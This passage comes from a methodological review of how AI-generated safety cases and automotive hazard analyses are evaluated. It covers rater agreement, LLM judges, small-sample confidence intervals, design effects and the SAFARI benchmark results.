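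Some of the disagreement may arise because raters understand "defeater" differently. Graydon and Lehman point out that published defeaters are sometimes just failure conditions, such as a loss of power, which an ordinary safety analysis should list anyway. A rater who expects a defeater to attack the reasoning will mark these down, but one who accepts any doubt about the system will not. Discussing such differences and agreeing on a rule usually raises kappa. The higher kappa then partly reflects how well the raters have learned the rule, and another pair of experts might have chosen a different one.

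### A classifier trained on the agreements

Rohlinger and colleagues wanted to replace these ratings with something more consistent. They used BERT to convert each defeater into numbers, then trained standard classifiers to predict the experts' scores for "what" and "why". They trained on 32 cruise-control and 42 CERN defeaters, nearly all of which the experts had agreed on, plus a few artificial examples of rare scores. Some versions also used information about the defeater's place in the argument, such as its similarity to the claim it challenges. The researchers then tested the classifiers on 42 cruise-control and 50 CERN defeaters on which the experts had disagreed about "what", "why" or both.

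The reported improvement of about 40 per cent in kappa with the classifier is mostly a change from strongly negative values to values near zero. On the cruise-control "why" scores, kappa was −0.50 between the two experts, −0.09 between the classifier and expert A, and 0.10 between the classifier and expert B.

The −0.50 is lower than the −0.024 calculated above because it covers only the test set, which the researchers had filled with defeaters the experts disagreed on. Almost any third rater would look better against such a baseline. A program that gave every defeater a 2 without reading it would have a kappa of exactly 0 with each expert. The classifier nearly did this, giving a 2 to 40 of the 42.

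The other headline result is an average F1 of 0.84. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a program's labels that are right with the share of true labels it finds. But the same classifier scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when measured against each expert separately. The higher figure apparently counts a match with either expert as correct, so if one expert says generic and the other says reasonable, both answers are counted as right.

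The classifier did better on the cruise-control "what" scores, where it had a kappa of 0.34 with each expert, while the experts had only 0.02 with each other. It rated six of the "what" parts generic, and the published counts imply that A had rated all six generic and B five of them. The classifier therefore found a few defeaters that both experts also considered weak, which is useful. It is also fast and, unlike a tired reviewer, gives the same text the same score each time.

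Training a program on the defeaters that A and B agree about doesn't help with the ones that divide them. The program learns only what the two experts have in common, so its answer on a disputed defeater is a third opinion, formed from 74 examples. Settling a dispute takes a fact from outside the ratings, such as whether the developers changed the safety case after reading the defeater. Viger and colleagues collected something close to this when they asked the developers which defeaters were real. Those answers would make a better training target than the experts' scores, although developers may be reluctant to admit errors in their own work.

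### Language models as reviewers

A model's ability to review assurance cases is harder to test than its ability to write them, because there is no public set of expert reviews to compare with. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four published GSN cases, for a lane management system, the Baidu Apollo component, an infusion pump and a messaging server. Each review applied one of four criteria from the GSN standard: whether the evidence can be traced to the main goal, whether the case follows the notation, whether it is complete and clear enough to understand, and whether the argument survives criticism.

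The researchers used three prompting strategies. The simplest prompt described the criterion, a longer one added steps for finding, describing and fixing each problem, and the longest also included an example review. With five runs of each setup, the study produced 960 reviews of only four cases.

Each judge also scored the case it was reviewing, from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (totally incorrect). The average scores ranged from 2.5 to 3.75, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the models jointly judged the cases "moderately correct". They also calculated Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, for each criterion and strategy. The values ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine of the twelve were negative. Fleiss' kappa counts scores of 2 and 3 as the same disagreement as scores of 1 and 5, so it somewhat exaggerates how much the judges disagreed. Even so, there is no sign that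 the four judges saw the same strengths and weaknesses in the cases.

To judge the quality of the reviews, two assessors separately rated a sample and met several times to agree on guidelines. One of them then rated all 960 reviews. The table shows that assessor's average scores for informativeness, coherence and usefulness combined, where 1 is best.

| Model | Criterion only | With steps | With steps and example |
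|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |

The steps raised every model's score by at least 0.7, which is large enough to take seriously. DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4.1 is only about 0.2 and is based on one person's judgement, so a second assessor might easily have reversed it.

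The combined score also hides differences between informativeness and usefulness. With steps and an example in the prompt, GPT-4.1 averaged 1.25 for informativeness on the traceability criterion but a worse 3.05 for usefulness. The steps told the model to name each issue, describe it and suggest a fix, and a review with those three parts will count as informative almost automatically, even if the issues weren't worth raising. For instance, the models often raised issues about supporting documents that the published cases mention but that the models had not been given.

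Some of the cases contain errors that anyone can check, and these offer a better test than the ratings do. The infusion pump case uses the label G3 for two different goals and repeats four other labels. In one review, GPT-4.1 listed all five duplicates. Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that neither G3 goal had any support, when one of them does. Yu and colleagues found that no model caught every duplicate consistently, though all of them usually caught at least half. Two raters should rarely disagree about how many duplicates a review found, so there is little need for kappa. However, errors of this kind are the least important, and a simple program could find them without a language model.

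Researchers can also check a model judge against experts before relying on it, as SAFARI, a benchmark of industrial hazard analyses, tried to do. Yu and colleagues had no expert scores for their four cases, so nobody knows whether a score of 3 was too harsh.

### Comparing the shape of arguments

Ikhwantri and Marijan avoided using raters by treating each assurance case as a network of nodes and links. Their program pairs the nodes of a generated case with the most similar nodes of the human one and counts how many of the human links also run between the paired nodes. If a generated case put a fault tree under the wrong goal, it would therefore match one fewer human link, but its cosine similarity to the human case would hardly change.

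For the X-ray and tyre-noise cases, the generated versions recovered 99 per cent of the human-written nodes, but the F1 for links was 0.18. For the cases built from patterns, they recovered 75 per cent of the nodes, and the F1 for links was 0.50. Ikhwantri and Marijan conclude that the model captures content more reliably than structure.

The node figures are weak support for this. The definition sets no minimum similarity for a pair, so a human node counts as recovered whenever the generated case has a spare node to pair with it. The generated X-ray and tyre-noise cases average 16 nodes against 11.5 in the references, which is enough to push recovery close to 100 per cent whatever the nodes contain. The pattern cases average 17 nodes against 24, and their recovery is lower. Low link scores are hard to interpret because the data available for the generated cases contained only the text of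 the nodes, and the researchers asked GPT-4o to work out the links afterwards. A low score could come from the original output or from GPT-4o's reconstruction.

They also trained graph neural networks, which learn from a graph's nodes and the links between them, to tell human cases from generated ones. The best networks were right on about 70 of 72 test cases, but always answering "generated" would have been right on 61. Only seven human cases in the whole collection use GSN, so at least four of the 11 human test cases were drone arguments in another format, and a network could have learned to recognise the format. The researchers found that the text of the nodes influenced the networks' decisions far more than the links did.

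Ikhwantri and Marijan rightly describe their networks as a diagnostic tool rather than a direct measure of quality. Even a real difference in structure would not show which structure is better, and an engineer who organised the press case around a machinery standard would also score badly on links.

### What disagreement does to "moderately correct"

Two of these studies use the phrase "moderately correct", one for cases written by a model and the other for cases written by experts. In the study by Sivakumar and colleagues, human raters gave GPT-4's imitations of expert safety cases an average of about 3 out of 5 for similarity. In the other, model judges gave expert-written cases an average of about 3 for quality. Because the scales and raters differ, these figures can't show that GPT-4 writes as well as an expert. But the label "moderately correct" alone doesn't show that a model's work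 is worse than an expert's.

An average near 3 is also weak evidence that the raters agreed. Suppose one rater scores four outputs 2, 4, 2 and 4, and another scores them 4, 2, 4 and 2. Both average 3, so a paper could report that two raters found the outputs moderately correct, although they disagreed about every one. Similarly, A and B gave the cruise-control defeaters average "why" scores of 1.72 and 1.65, a negligible difference, yet they agreed no better than chance on individual defeaters. These scores still support the claim that most of the reasons were acceptable, at least to these two experts, but not the claim that a particular reason was weak. An engineer deciding what to fix needs to know which reasons are weak.

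Raters' average scores sometimes differ as well. On the 50 disputed CERN defeaters, A gave the "what" part an average of 1.46 and B gave it 1.84, a gap of about a fifth of the scale's length. When Sivakumar and colleagues added facts to the X-ray prompt, scores rose by half a point, which is an eighth of the length of their scale. Disputed defeaters exaggerate the usual difference between two raters, but a change of rater can matter as much as a change of prompt.

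Readers of the GPT-4 study can't tell whether "moderately correct" describes the output or a compromise between raters who disagreed, because its three raters met to settle their disagreements and the published averages use the settled scores. Raters can still settle their disagreements this way and also publish their separate scores from before the discussion, which would let readers check.

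## Statistical theory: what five or ten reference cases can show

Even if two engineers always agree about which of a model's safety cases are acceptable, the small number of cases still limits what the test can show. If the model wrote an acceptable case for each of the five systems in the test, the developers of a sixth system would still be uncertain how likely it is to do so for theirs.

A *confidence interval* is a range of success rates that are compatible with the test results. If researchers repeated a test many times with new cases and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals should contain the true success rate. The share that actually do is the method's *coverage*. If coverage is below 95 per cent, researchers who use the method are more confident than their data justify.

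### Five successes in five

If the true success rate is p, the chance of five successes in a row is p⁵. A 95 per cent interval conventionally leaves 2.5 per cent for error at each end, so its lower end is the rate at which five in a row would happen only 2.5 per cent of the time. Solving p⁵ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 0.48. The upper end is 100 per cent, because a perfect model would also succeed five times. Five successes in five cases are therefore compatible with a model that fails about half the time.

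For eight successes in ten, the lower end of the interval is 44 per cent, the success rate at which eight or more successes would happen 2.5 per cent of the time. The upper end is 97 per cent, the rate at which eight or fewer would happen 2.5 per cent of the time.

These are *exact* intervals, or Clopper–Pearson intervals. *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) gives the general formula for x successes in n cases. The lower end is the 2.5 per cent point of a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, and the upper end is the 97.5 per cent point of a beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and n − x. Coverage never drops below 95 per cent, however few cases there are, but strong claims need many cases. A model would have to succeed 36 times in a row to raise the lower end above 90 per cent, and 368 times to raise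 it above 99 per cent.

Textbooks usually teach a simpler interval based on the normal distribution, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate. For five successes in five, p̂ is 1, so the term under the root is 0 and the interval runs from 100 to 100 per cent, which, taken literally, would mean that the model never fails.

| Method | 5 of 5 | 8 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal (textbook) | 100% to 100% | 55% to 105% |
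| Exact | 48% to 100% | 44% to 97% |
| Wilson | 57% to 100% | 49% to 94% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 54% to 100% | 48% to 94% |

The Wilson interval also uses the normal distribution, but it calculates the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed rate, so its width is never zero. Agresti and Coull calculated the average coverage of three methods over all true rates from 0 to 100 per cent.

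| Cases | Normal | Exact | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 97.3% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 96.5% | 95.1% |

Agresti and Coull prefer Wilson's interval because the exact one is wider than necessary. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, also recommend Wilson's interval for small samples, along with a similar Bayesian interval. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) points out, with examples from that year, that practitioners still use exact intervals widely.

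There is good reason to stay with the exact interval for safety work. The Wilson interval's coverage is right on average but drops when the true success rate is very high or very low, and a company claiming that its tool almost never fails is claiming a very high rate. With ten cases and a true success rate of 98.2 per cent, Wilson's coverage is only 83.5 per cent.

These methods all assume that the cases are a random sample of the systems the reader cares about. Researchers who take whatever safety cases they can find in published papers do not have such a sample, and no formula can correct for that. The 48 per cent therefore describes how often the model would succeed on more cases like those five.

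### Simulations with small tests

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against normal intervals in their position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. The central limit theorem (CLT) states that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a normal distribution. The textbook interval relies on this theorem, but small tests have too few scores to meet its condition.

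One study drew 100 true success rates at random and simulated 80,000 tests, 200 for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). It built confidence intervals by several methods and counted how many contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95 per cent interval contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time, close to the figure Agresti and Coull reported 27 years earlier. On a real test of 20 tool-use questions, the normal intervals for some models extended outside the possible range of 0 to 100 per cent, and others had zero width.

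Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval did well at every size. The Bayesian result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulation drew its true rates from the same distribution that the Bayesian method assumed, which guarantees correct average coverage. When Bowyer and colleagues drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide with few questions, which is safer than too narrow, and improved as the number of questions grew.

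Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared more methods and built the best ones into evalstats, a free software package that picks a method to suit the data. The pass-or-fail simulations used 12 true pass rates, from 2 to 98 per cent, with 2,000 simulated tests for each combination of rate and sample size. Arawjo also drew small random samples from large real benchmarks, treating the score on the whole benchmark as the true score.

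With 15 cases, the normal interval covered the true rate 69 per cent of the time in the simulations and 85 per cent on the real data. Wilson's interval covered it 96 per cent of the time on both. The normal interval probably did worse in the simulations because seven of the 12 rates lie within ten points of 0 or 100 per cent, where it is least accurate. Scores on a five-point scale were much less of a problem. For these, the ordinary *t*-interval, which widens the normal interval to allow for a small sample, reached 94.5 per cent coverage with 15 cases.

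The *bootstrap* is an alternative that draws new samples from the researcher's own data, with repeats, and measures how much the result varies. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a common way to calculate intervals. In Arawjo's simulations with 15 pass-or-fail cases it did no better than the normal interval, and Arawjo advises against it for fewer than 100 cases. The problem is clear when all five cases in a set of five pass, because every new sample then contains five passes and the bootstrap interval also has zero width.

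The evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. The three studies that asked models to recreate published safety cases scored them on one, two and four systems, so all three fall below that minimum. Arawjo chose the cut-off of 15, loosely guided by the simulations, and it is not a mathematical limit. The exact interval is still valid with five cases or even two, but it is so wide that it rules out very little.

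### Two prompts on the same cases

Many studies compare two prompts on the same reference cases. Comparing them case by case is more precise than comparing two separate averages, because a hard case lowers both scores and taking the difference removes that shared effect. The simplest such comparison is the *sign test*, which counts the cases on which prompt B beat prompt A.

Suppose B wins on all five cases. If the two prompts were equally good, each case would be a coin toss, and B would win all five with probability (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. A two-sided test also counts the equally unlikely result that A wins all five, so the *p-value*, the probability of a result at least this lopsided when there is no real difference, is 2/32 = 0.0625. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so this test cannot give a significant result on five cases, however large B's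 margins are. With six wins in six, the p-value is 2/64, or about 0.031. The study of safety case patterns scored four systems, for which the lowest possible p-value is 0.125.

Six is a bare minimum for three reasons:

- All six cases must point the same way. If one case favours the other prompt, the researcher needs eight wins out of nine.
- A real advantage may not show up. If B truly beats A on 80 per cent of systems, it will win six out of six only 26 per cent of the time. An 80 per cent chance of a significant result takes about 20 cases.
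- Most studies compare more than two prompts. Four prompts make six pairs, and the simplest correction for making six comparisons divides the 0.05 by six. Passing that takes eight wins out of eight.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the differences, but its lowest possible p-value on five cases is the same 0.0625. A paired *t*-test can go lower because it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, which five cases are too few to confirm.

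Researchers can also get a small p-value by counting repeated runs of the same case as separate cases. If B wins on all five cases in each of four runs, that makes 20 wins in 20 and a p-value of about two in a million. That p-value is evidence only about whether B is better on those five cases.

Arawjo gives an example of choosing a prompt by its score without statistical analysis. A small model sorted 120 customer-support messages under eight prompts. Arawjo then drew 20 of the messages at random, 5,000 times, and picked the highest-scoring prompt each time. In 43 per cent of the draws, that prompt was not the best one. In one draw, the eight prompts scored between 35 and 65 per cent, but the intervals for the lowest score (18 to 57 per cent) and the highest (43 to 82 per cent) still overlapped.

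After correcting for the 28 possible comparisons among eight prompts, evalstats ruled out even the worst prompt in only 3 per cent of samples of 20 messages, but in 97 per cent of samples of 80. A test on 20 cases that finds no winner among the eight is therefore working correctly, and a winner found on only four cases is probably due to chance.

### Why more runs do not replace more cases

Sivakumar and colleagues collected 32 outputs from two cases, 16 from each. Outputs for the same case tend to resemble each other, since a system that is hard to argue about is hard in every run. Statisticians measure the resemblance with a correlation, ρ. At 0, two outputs for one case are no more alike than outputs for different cases, and at 1 they always get the same score. With m outputs per case, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent outputs by a factor called the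 *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With two cases, 16 outputs per case and a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between outputs from the same case, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5. The 32 outputs therefore give about as much information as 32 / 8.5 ≈ 3.8 independent ones. More runs per case would add little, because the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of cases divided by ρ, which is four here.

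The 0.5 is only an assumption, because Sivakumar and colleagues published no scores for individual runs. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation on two large tests of other skills. In GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics questions generated from templates, scores on variants of the same template had a correlation of 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, scores on tasks from the same project had a correlation of only 0.037.

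With a correlation of 0.74, the 32 outputs would be equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and with 0.037, to about 21. Repeated runs on one safety case are probably more like the mathematics variants, because every run uses the same system and the same reference, whereas two tasks from one software project can have little in common.

Qiu also measured this effect. When a small model answered 100 questions from 100 templates, its score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one test to another. When the 100 questions came from only ten templates, the score varied by 9.2 points, and 95 per cent confidence intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time.

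Resampling whole templates instead of single questions raised coverage to 85 per cent, but the method works poorly when there are very few sources. On the programming test, intervals made by resampling whole projects had 53 per cent coverage with two projects and zero with one. Two projects give almost no information about how much projects differ, and further calculation on the same data cannot supply it.

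Qiu estimates the correlation from earlier results and uses it to widen the interval, which brought coverage on the mathematics test back to between 93 and 98 per cent. But the correlation is specific to each combination of model and test, and Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 separate sources. For safety cases, a pilot of that size would need more systems than any of the recreation studies had.

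### The variance of an average score

The design effect treats all outputs for one case alike, but researchers can also vary the wording of the prompt. Suppose they test n cases with m wordings and run every combination k times. Each score is then the sum of five parts: the model's overall average, an effect of the case, an effect of the wording, an extra effect of pairing that wording with that case (the *interaction*), and the chance variation of that run.

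The average of all nmk scores contains n different case effects, each with the same weight. Averaging n independent effects divides their variance by n, so the cases contribute Vcase/n. In the same way, the m wording effects contribute Vwording/m. There are nm combinations of case and wording, which contribute Vinteraction/(nm), and nmk separate runs, which contribute Vrun/(nmk). The effects are independent, so the variances add up:

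variance of the average = Vcase/n + Vwording/m + Vinteraction/(nm) + Vrun/(nmk)

Only the last term contains k, the number of runs. Qiu uses a similar formula, with terms for sources, problems and attempts but not for wording.

For scores between 0 and 1, illustrative variances are 0.04 for cases, 0.01 for wordings, 0.01 for their interaction and 0.02 for runs. The *standard error* is the square root of the average score's variance, and it measures how far that average typically lies from the true one.

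| Cases | Wordings | Runs of each combination | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 200 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 25 | 1 | 50 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1 | 5 | 50 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 50 | 0.08 |

The first design uses four times as many runs as the last but has more than twice the error. Its variance is 0.0351, of which the two cases contribute 0.02, the single wording 0.01, the interaction 0.005 and the runs 0.0001. Its 200 runs reduce only the smallest source of error. The fourth design has fifty cases but only one wording, and its error is still 0.11, nearly all of it from the wording.

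The same reasoning applies when comparing two prompting strategies. Testing both on the same cases cancels the case effects, but if each strategy has only one wording, the difference between them still contains two wording effects. With these values, the wording effects alone give a standard error of √(0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.14, which adding cases or runs cannot reduce.

Which terms matter depends on the question. A company that will use one fixed prompt can drop the variance between wordings, because it doesn't need to know how other wordings would have done. Researchers who want to know only how GPT-4 does on one X-ray machine and one tyre-noise detector can drop the variance between cases, and 100 runs of each works very well for them. Papers usually draw conclusions about safety cases in general, so they need to include every term.

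The example's variance of 0.04 between cases may be too low. In the pattern study, the midpoints of GPT-4o's near-match ranges on the four systems have a variance of about 0.09. Researchers measured the effects of wording in separate experiments, by rewording one prompt many times.

A small study also can't reliably estimate the variance between cases. With two cases, a 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation between cases runs from about half the observed value to 32 times it, even if the scores follow a normal distribution. In the study by Sivakumar and colleagues, the fullest GPT-4 prompt averaged 2.5 on one case and 3.5 on the other. The resulting *t*-interval for the average over all such cases is −3.4 to 9.4, on a scale of 1 to 5. With ten cases, the interval for the standard deviation shrinks to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the observed value, which is rough but usable.

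### When a model does the scoring

A model judge can score thousands of outputs cheaply, but using one to get around small numbers can produce false findings, even when it agrees closely with human raters. Researchers usually compare the judge with a few human ratings, report a high kappa and then run their tests on the judge's scores. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of a false finding with five-point ratings was highest when agreement was between about 0.80 and 0.90, which most researchers would call excellent. This is probably because a judge with little random error but a slight bias, for example towards longer answers, produces a small difference that looks very certain.

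Six models scored 860 student essays on four topics, and Arawjo averaged their scores. The averaged scores agreed well with human raters (weighted kappa = 0.66) and differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002). Human scores for all 860 essays did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47).

The package corrects for this with *prediction-powered inference*. People rate a random sample of the outputs, and the package uses those ratings to estimate the judge's errors, adjust the result and widen the interval to allow for uncertainty in the adjustment. On the essays, the corrected p-value was 0.31. According to Arawjo's formula, 30 human ratings per topic combined with 300 judge scores are as informative as about 47 human ratings, if the squared correlation between judge and people is 0.4.

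This gain depends on having many more outputs than people can rate. With five or ten reference cases, people can rate every output, so the formula gives no gain. A judge reduces the rating work but doesn't add new systems to the test.

### What a few cases can still establish

One case is enough to refute a universal claim. If a vendor claimed that Gemini 2.0 Flash never misreads a safety case, the model's mistake about the infusion pump's goals would disprove it. The refutation works only if the claim is an "always" or "never" claim and anyone can check the error, because an error that experts dispute doesn't refute the claim. It also requires a saved prompt, output and model version, since the next version may not make the same mistake.

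A single success can likewise show that a model is able to do a task, as long as the answer was not in its training data or its prompt. Neither kind of evidence shows what a model usually does, which is what most claims in these papers are about.

Case-study researchers can also generalise from an explanation instead of a sample, which methodologists call *analytic generalisation*. For example, GPT-4o may have done well on ACAS Xu by copying the pattern almost unchanged. If so, it should do badly on any system whose finished case departs a long way from its pattern. A researcher could pick one such system and one whose case follows its pattern closely, and write down the predicted results before running the test. If both results matched the predictions, they would support the explanation better than ten conveniently chosen cases with a good average.

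This approach needs a falsifiable explanation, cases chosen to test it, and serious consideration of rival explanations, such as the model being more familiar with one system than the other. Failure on a simple case is also stronger evidence than success. If a model cannot produce a sound argument for a five-node press, there is good reason to doubt it on a 500-page air traffic control case, but success on the press gives little reason for confidence on the larger case. Even a good explanation can't supply a success rate.

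A third option is to pool related cases with a Bayesian model. Bowyer and colleagues describe one in which each group of questions has its own success rate, and these rates vary around an overall rate. Applied to safety cases, each system would be a group and its repeated runs would be the questions. The model uses data from all the systems to estimate each one's success rate, which pulls extreme results towards the average. In simulations with grouped questions, it was the only method they tested that had the right coverage at every test size. The standard correction for grouped data, *clustered standard errors*, had too little coverage on small tests.

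Pooling requires cases related enough for one to be informative about another, and an infusion pump and an instant messaging server may not be. It also requires an assumption about how widely success rates vary across cases. Bowyer and colleagues tried several distributions for the overall rate, but every simulation drew the variation across cases from the distribution their model assumed, so the results do not show how well the method works when that assumption is wrong. Arawjo finds the Bayesian approach appealing but notes that such assumptions are hard for users to choose.

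With only two or four cases, the data can barely correct a poor assumption about the scatter, as 50 cases would, so the assumption largely determines how wide the interval is. Researchers who pool a handful of safety cases should therefore publish the interval under several assumptions, so that readers can see how much of the result came from the cases.

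## A large benchmark: 3,000 industrial hazard analyses

Pooling can only partly make up for having few cases, and the alternative is to collect more. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for hazard analysis. They collected 3,000 hazard records from car industry projects, removed details that could identify the vehicles or suppliers, and used the records to test nine language models. The test set has 1,000 records, whereas the recreation studies had four systems at most, so the results depend much less on which records happened to be chosen. This makes it easier to see the problems that a larger test doesn't fix.

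### How engineers rate a hazard

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems in production road vehicles malfunction. The part that sets out HARA is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). Engineers combine a malfunction with a driving situation, for example a car that accelerates by itself while a cyclist crosses in front of it. This combination is a *hazardous event*, and they give it three ratings. *Severity* is how badly people could be hurt, *exposure* is how often drivers are in that situation, and *controllability* is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm. Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, list the classes:

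| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Less than once a year | At least 99% of people avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries | A few times a year | At least 90% avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Once a month or more | Fewer than 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | – | Almost every drive | – |

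The three ratings determine the *Automotive Safety Integrity Level* (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A are rated QM ("quality management"), meaning that ordinary quality procedures are enough and the standard requires no special safety measures. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (Becker, Nasser and Attioui, 2020), a report for the US road safety regulator, reproduces the standard's lookup table. For ratings of 1 and above, the table amounts to adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

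An error of one class in a single rating therefore moves the result by one level, unless the total stays at 6 or below. An engineer who rates severity one class too high and exposure one class too low still gets the right ASIL, because the two errors cancel out. QM is the easiest level to reach by mistake, because 18 of the table's 36 combinations lead to it and only one leads to D.

### The records and the two tasks

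All 3,000 records concern the same malfunction, in which the car produces drive force or torque that nobody asked for. Each record has eleven input fields. Two of them, the failure mode and the resulting hazard, are the same in every record. The other nine describe the situation, including the road layout, the weather, the other road user, and the speeds and relative position of the car and that road user.

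In the first task, the model describes the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. In the second, it rates severity, exposure and controllability, writes a safety goal, and estimates how long the car can tolerate the fault before harm follows. A program then works out the ASIL from the model's ratings. In one record, the car is slowing down at an urban junction at 40 km/h while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The experts rated this E4, S3 and C1, which add up to 8 and give ASIL B. A model agreed on exposure and severity but chose C3, which raised the total to 10 and gave ASIL D.

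Certified safety engineers wrote the original records in workshops. For the benchmark, two engineers independently reviewed each record and agreed about 90 per cent of the time, and a senior engineer settled the disagreements. This agreement is far better than that between the two experts who scored defeaters, but those experts scored each item from scratch, whereas these reviewers checked existing entries. If each reviewer accepted 95 per cent of the entries and objected to the others at random, they would still agree 90.5 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues report no kappa, which would correct for this chance agreement.

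### Describing the hazard

A model judge, Qwen3.6-Max, scored the written answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with the experts' text, and Wu and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. They also had certified engineers rate 180 of the outputs. The rank correlation between the judge and the engineers was between 0.81 and 0.95, depending on what they were scoring, so they ranked the outputs in much the same order. This check does not show that the judge's scores are at the right level, because a judge that always scored one point too low would have the same correlation.

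The level matters here because scores differ widely between the parts of the task. Given worked examples, every model scored at least 0.95 for naming the people at risk. No model scored above 0.20 (about 1.8 on the original scale) for describing the hazardous event. Wu and colleagues conclude that models generally describe hazardous events well and rate them badly, but their scores don't support the first claim. The averages for the first task look respectable mainly because of the high scores for naming the people at risk. The input nearly states who these people are, since it includes the other road user and whether the car has a driver.

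Some of the low scores may not be due to errors by the model. In one example, the experts wrote that the car was on a downhill road and the model wrote that the road was straight. Wu and colleagues count the missing slope as an omission, but the situation as printed in their paper doesn't mention a slope.

### Why accuracy and macro-F1 disagree

The ASIL results need no judge, because a program can compare each level with the experts' level. GPT-5.5 had the highest macro-F1, 0.261, and an accuracy of 0.415. *Accuracy* is the share of records with the right level. *Macro-F1* is the average of the levels' F1 scores, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. F1 for a level is twice the number of correct answers at that level, divided by the total number of times the model and the experts gave that level.

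The records are skewed towards QM, so the two measures can rank models differently. Suppose 700 of a test's 1,000 records are QM. Model X answers QM every time, while Model Y gets half of the records right at every level.

| Level | Records | X: correct | X: F1 | Y: times given | Y: correct | Y: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QM | 700 | 700 | 0.82 | 395 | 350 | 0.64 |
| A | 150 | 0 | 0 | 255 | 75 | 0.37 |
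| B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 210 | 50 | 0.32 |
| C | 50 | 0 | 0 | 140 | 25 | 0.26 |
| Overall | 1,000 | Accuracy 0.70 | Macro-F1 0.21 | | Accuracy 0.50 | Macro-F1 0.40 |

X has the higher accuracy, although it ignores its input and misses every dangerous event. Y has the higher macro-F1, and it wrongly gives a QM rating to only 45 of the 300 records that need safety measures. These proportions are invented, but they illustrate how a program that always answers QM can get close to 0.261 without any knowledge of cars.

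A low macro-F1 can also result from how the score is averaged. The experts never gave any record ASIL D, but models sometimes did. If the scoring program counts D as a fifth level, any model that uses D gets an F1 of zero for that level, and GPT-5.5's macro-F1 of 0.261 would be 0.326 if averaged over the other four. Wu and colleagues don't say whether they counted D.

They did compare the models with a short set of rules. For example, the rules rate severity as S3 whenever the other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist, and controllability as C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is within the safe distance. The rules had a macro-F1 of 0.171 for ASIL, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

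### Asking for reasoning

Wu and colleagues tested two prompting strategies. The few-shot prompt contained three worked examples from the training records. The chain-of-thought prompt used the same examples and also asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering. This comparison is cleaner than those in most of the recreation studies, where the strategies differed in several ways at once. The table shows results for six of the nine models.

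| Model | Accuracy, examples only | Accuracy, with reasoning | Macro-F1, examples only | Macro-F1, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.415 | 0.214 | 0.261 | 0.122 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 0.359 | 0.213 | 0.238 | 0.155 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.387 | 0.446 | 0.259 | 0.202 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.312 | 0.377 | 0.217 | 0.178 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.174 | 0.383 | 0.164 | 0.182 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.237 | 0.533 | 0.178 | 0.247 |

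With examples only, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate of the nine models and Qwen3.5-122B was seventh. With reasoning, Qwen3.5-122B was the most accurate, and GPT-5.5's accuracy fell by nearly half. The 95 per cent interval for an accuracy measured on 1,000 records is about ±3 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain changes of 20 and 30 points. A company that tested only one of the two prompts would not have found the most accurate model for the other.

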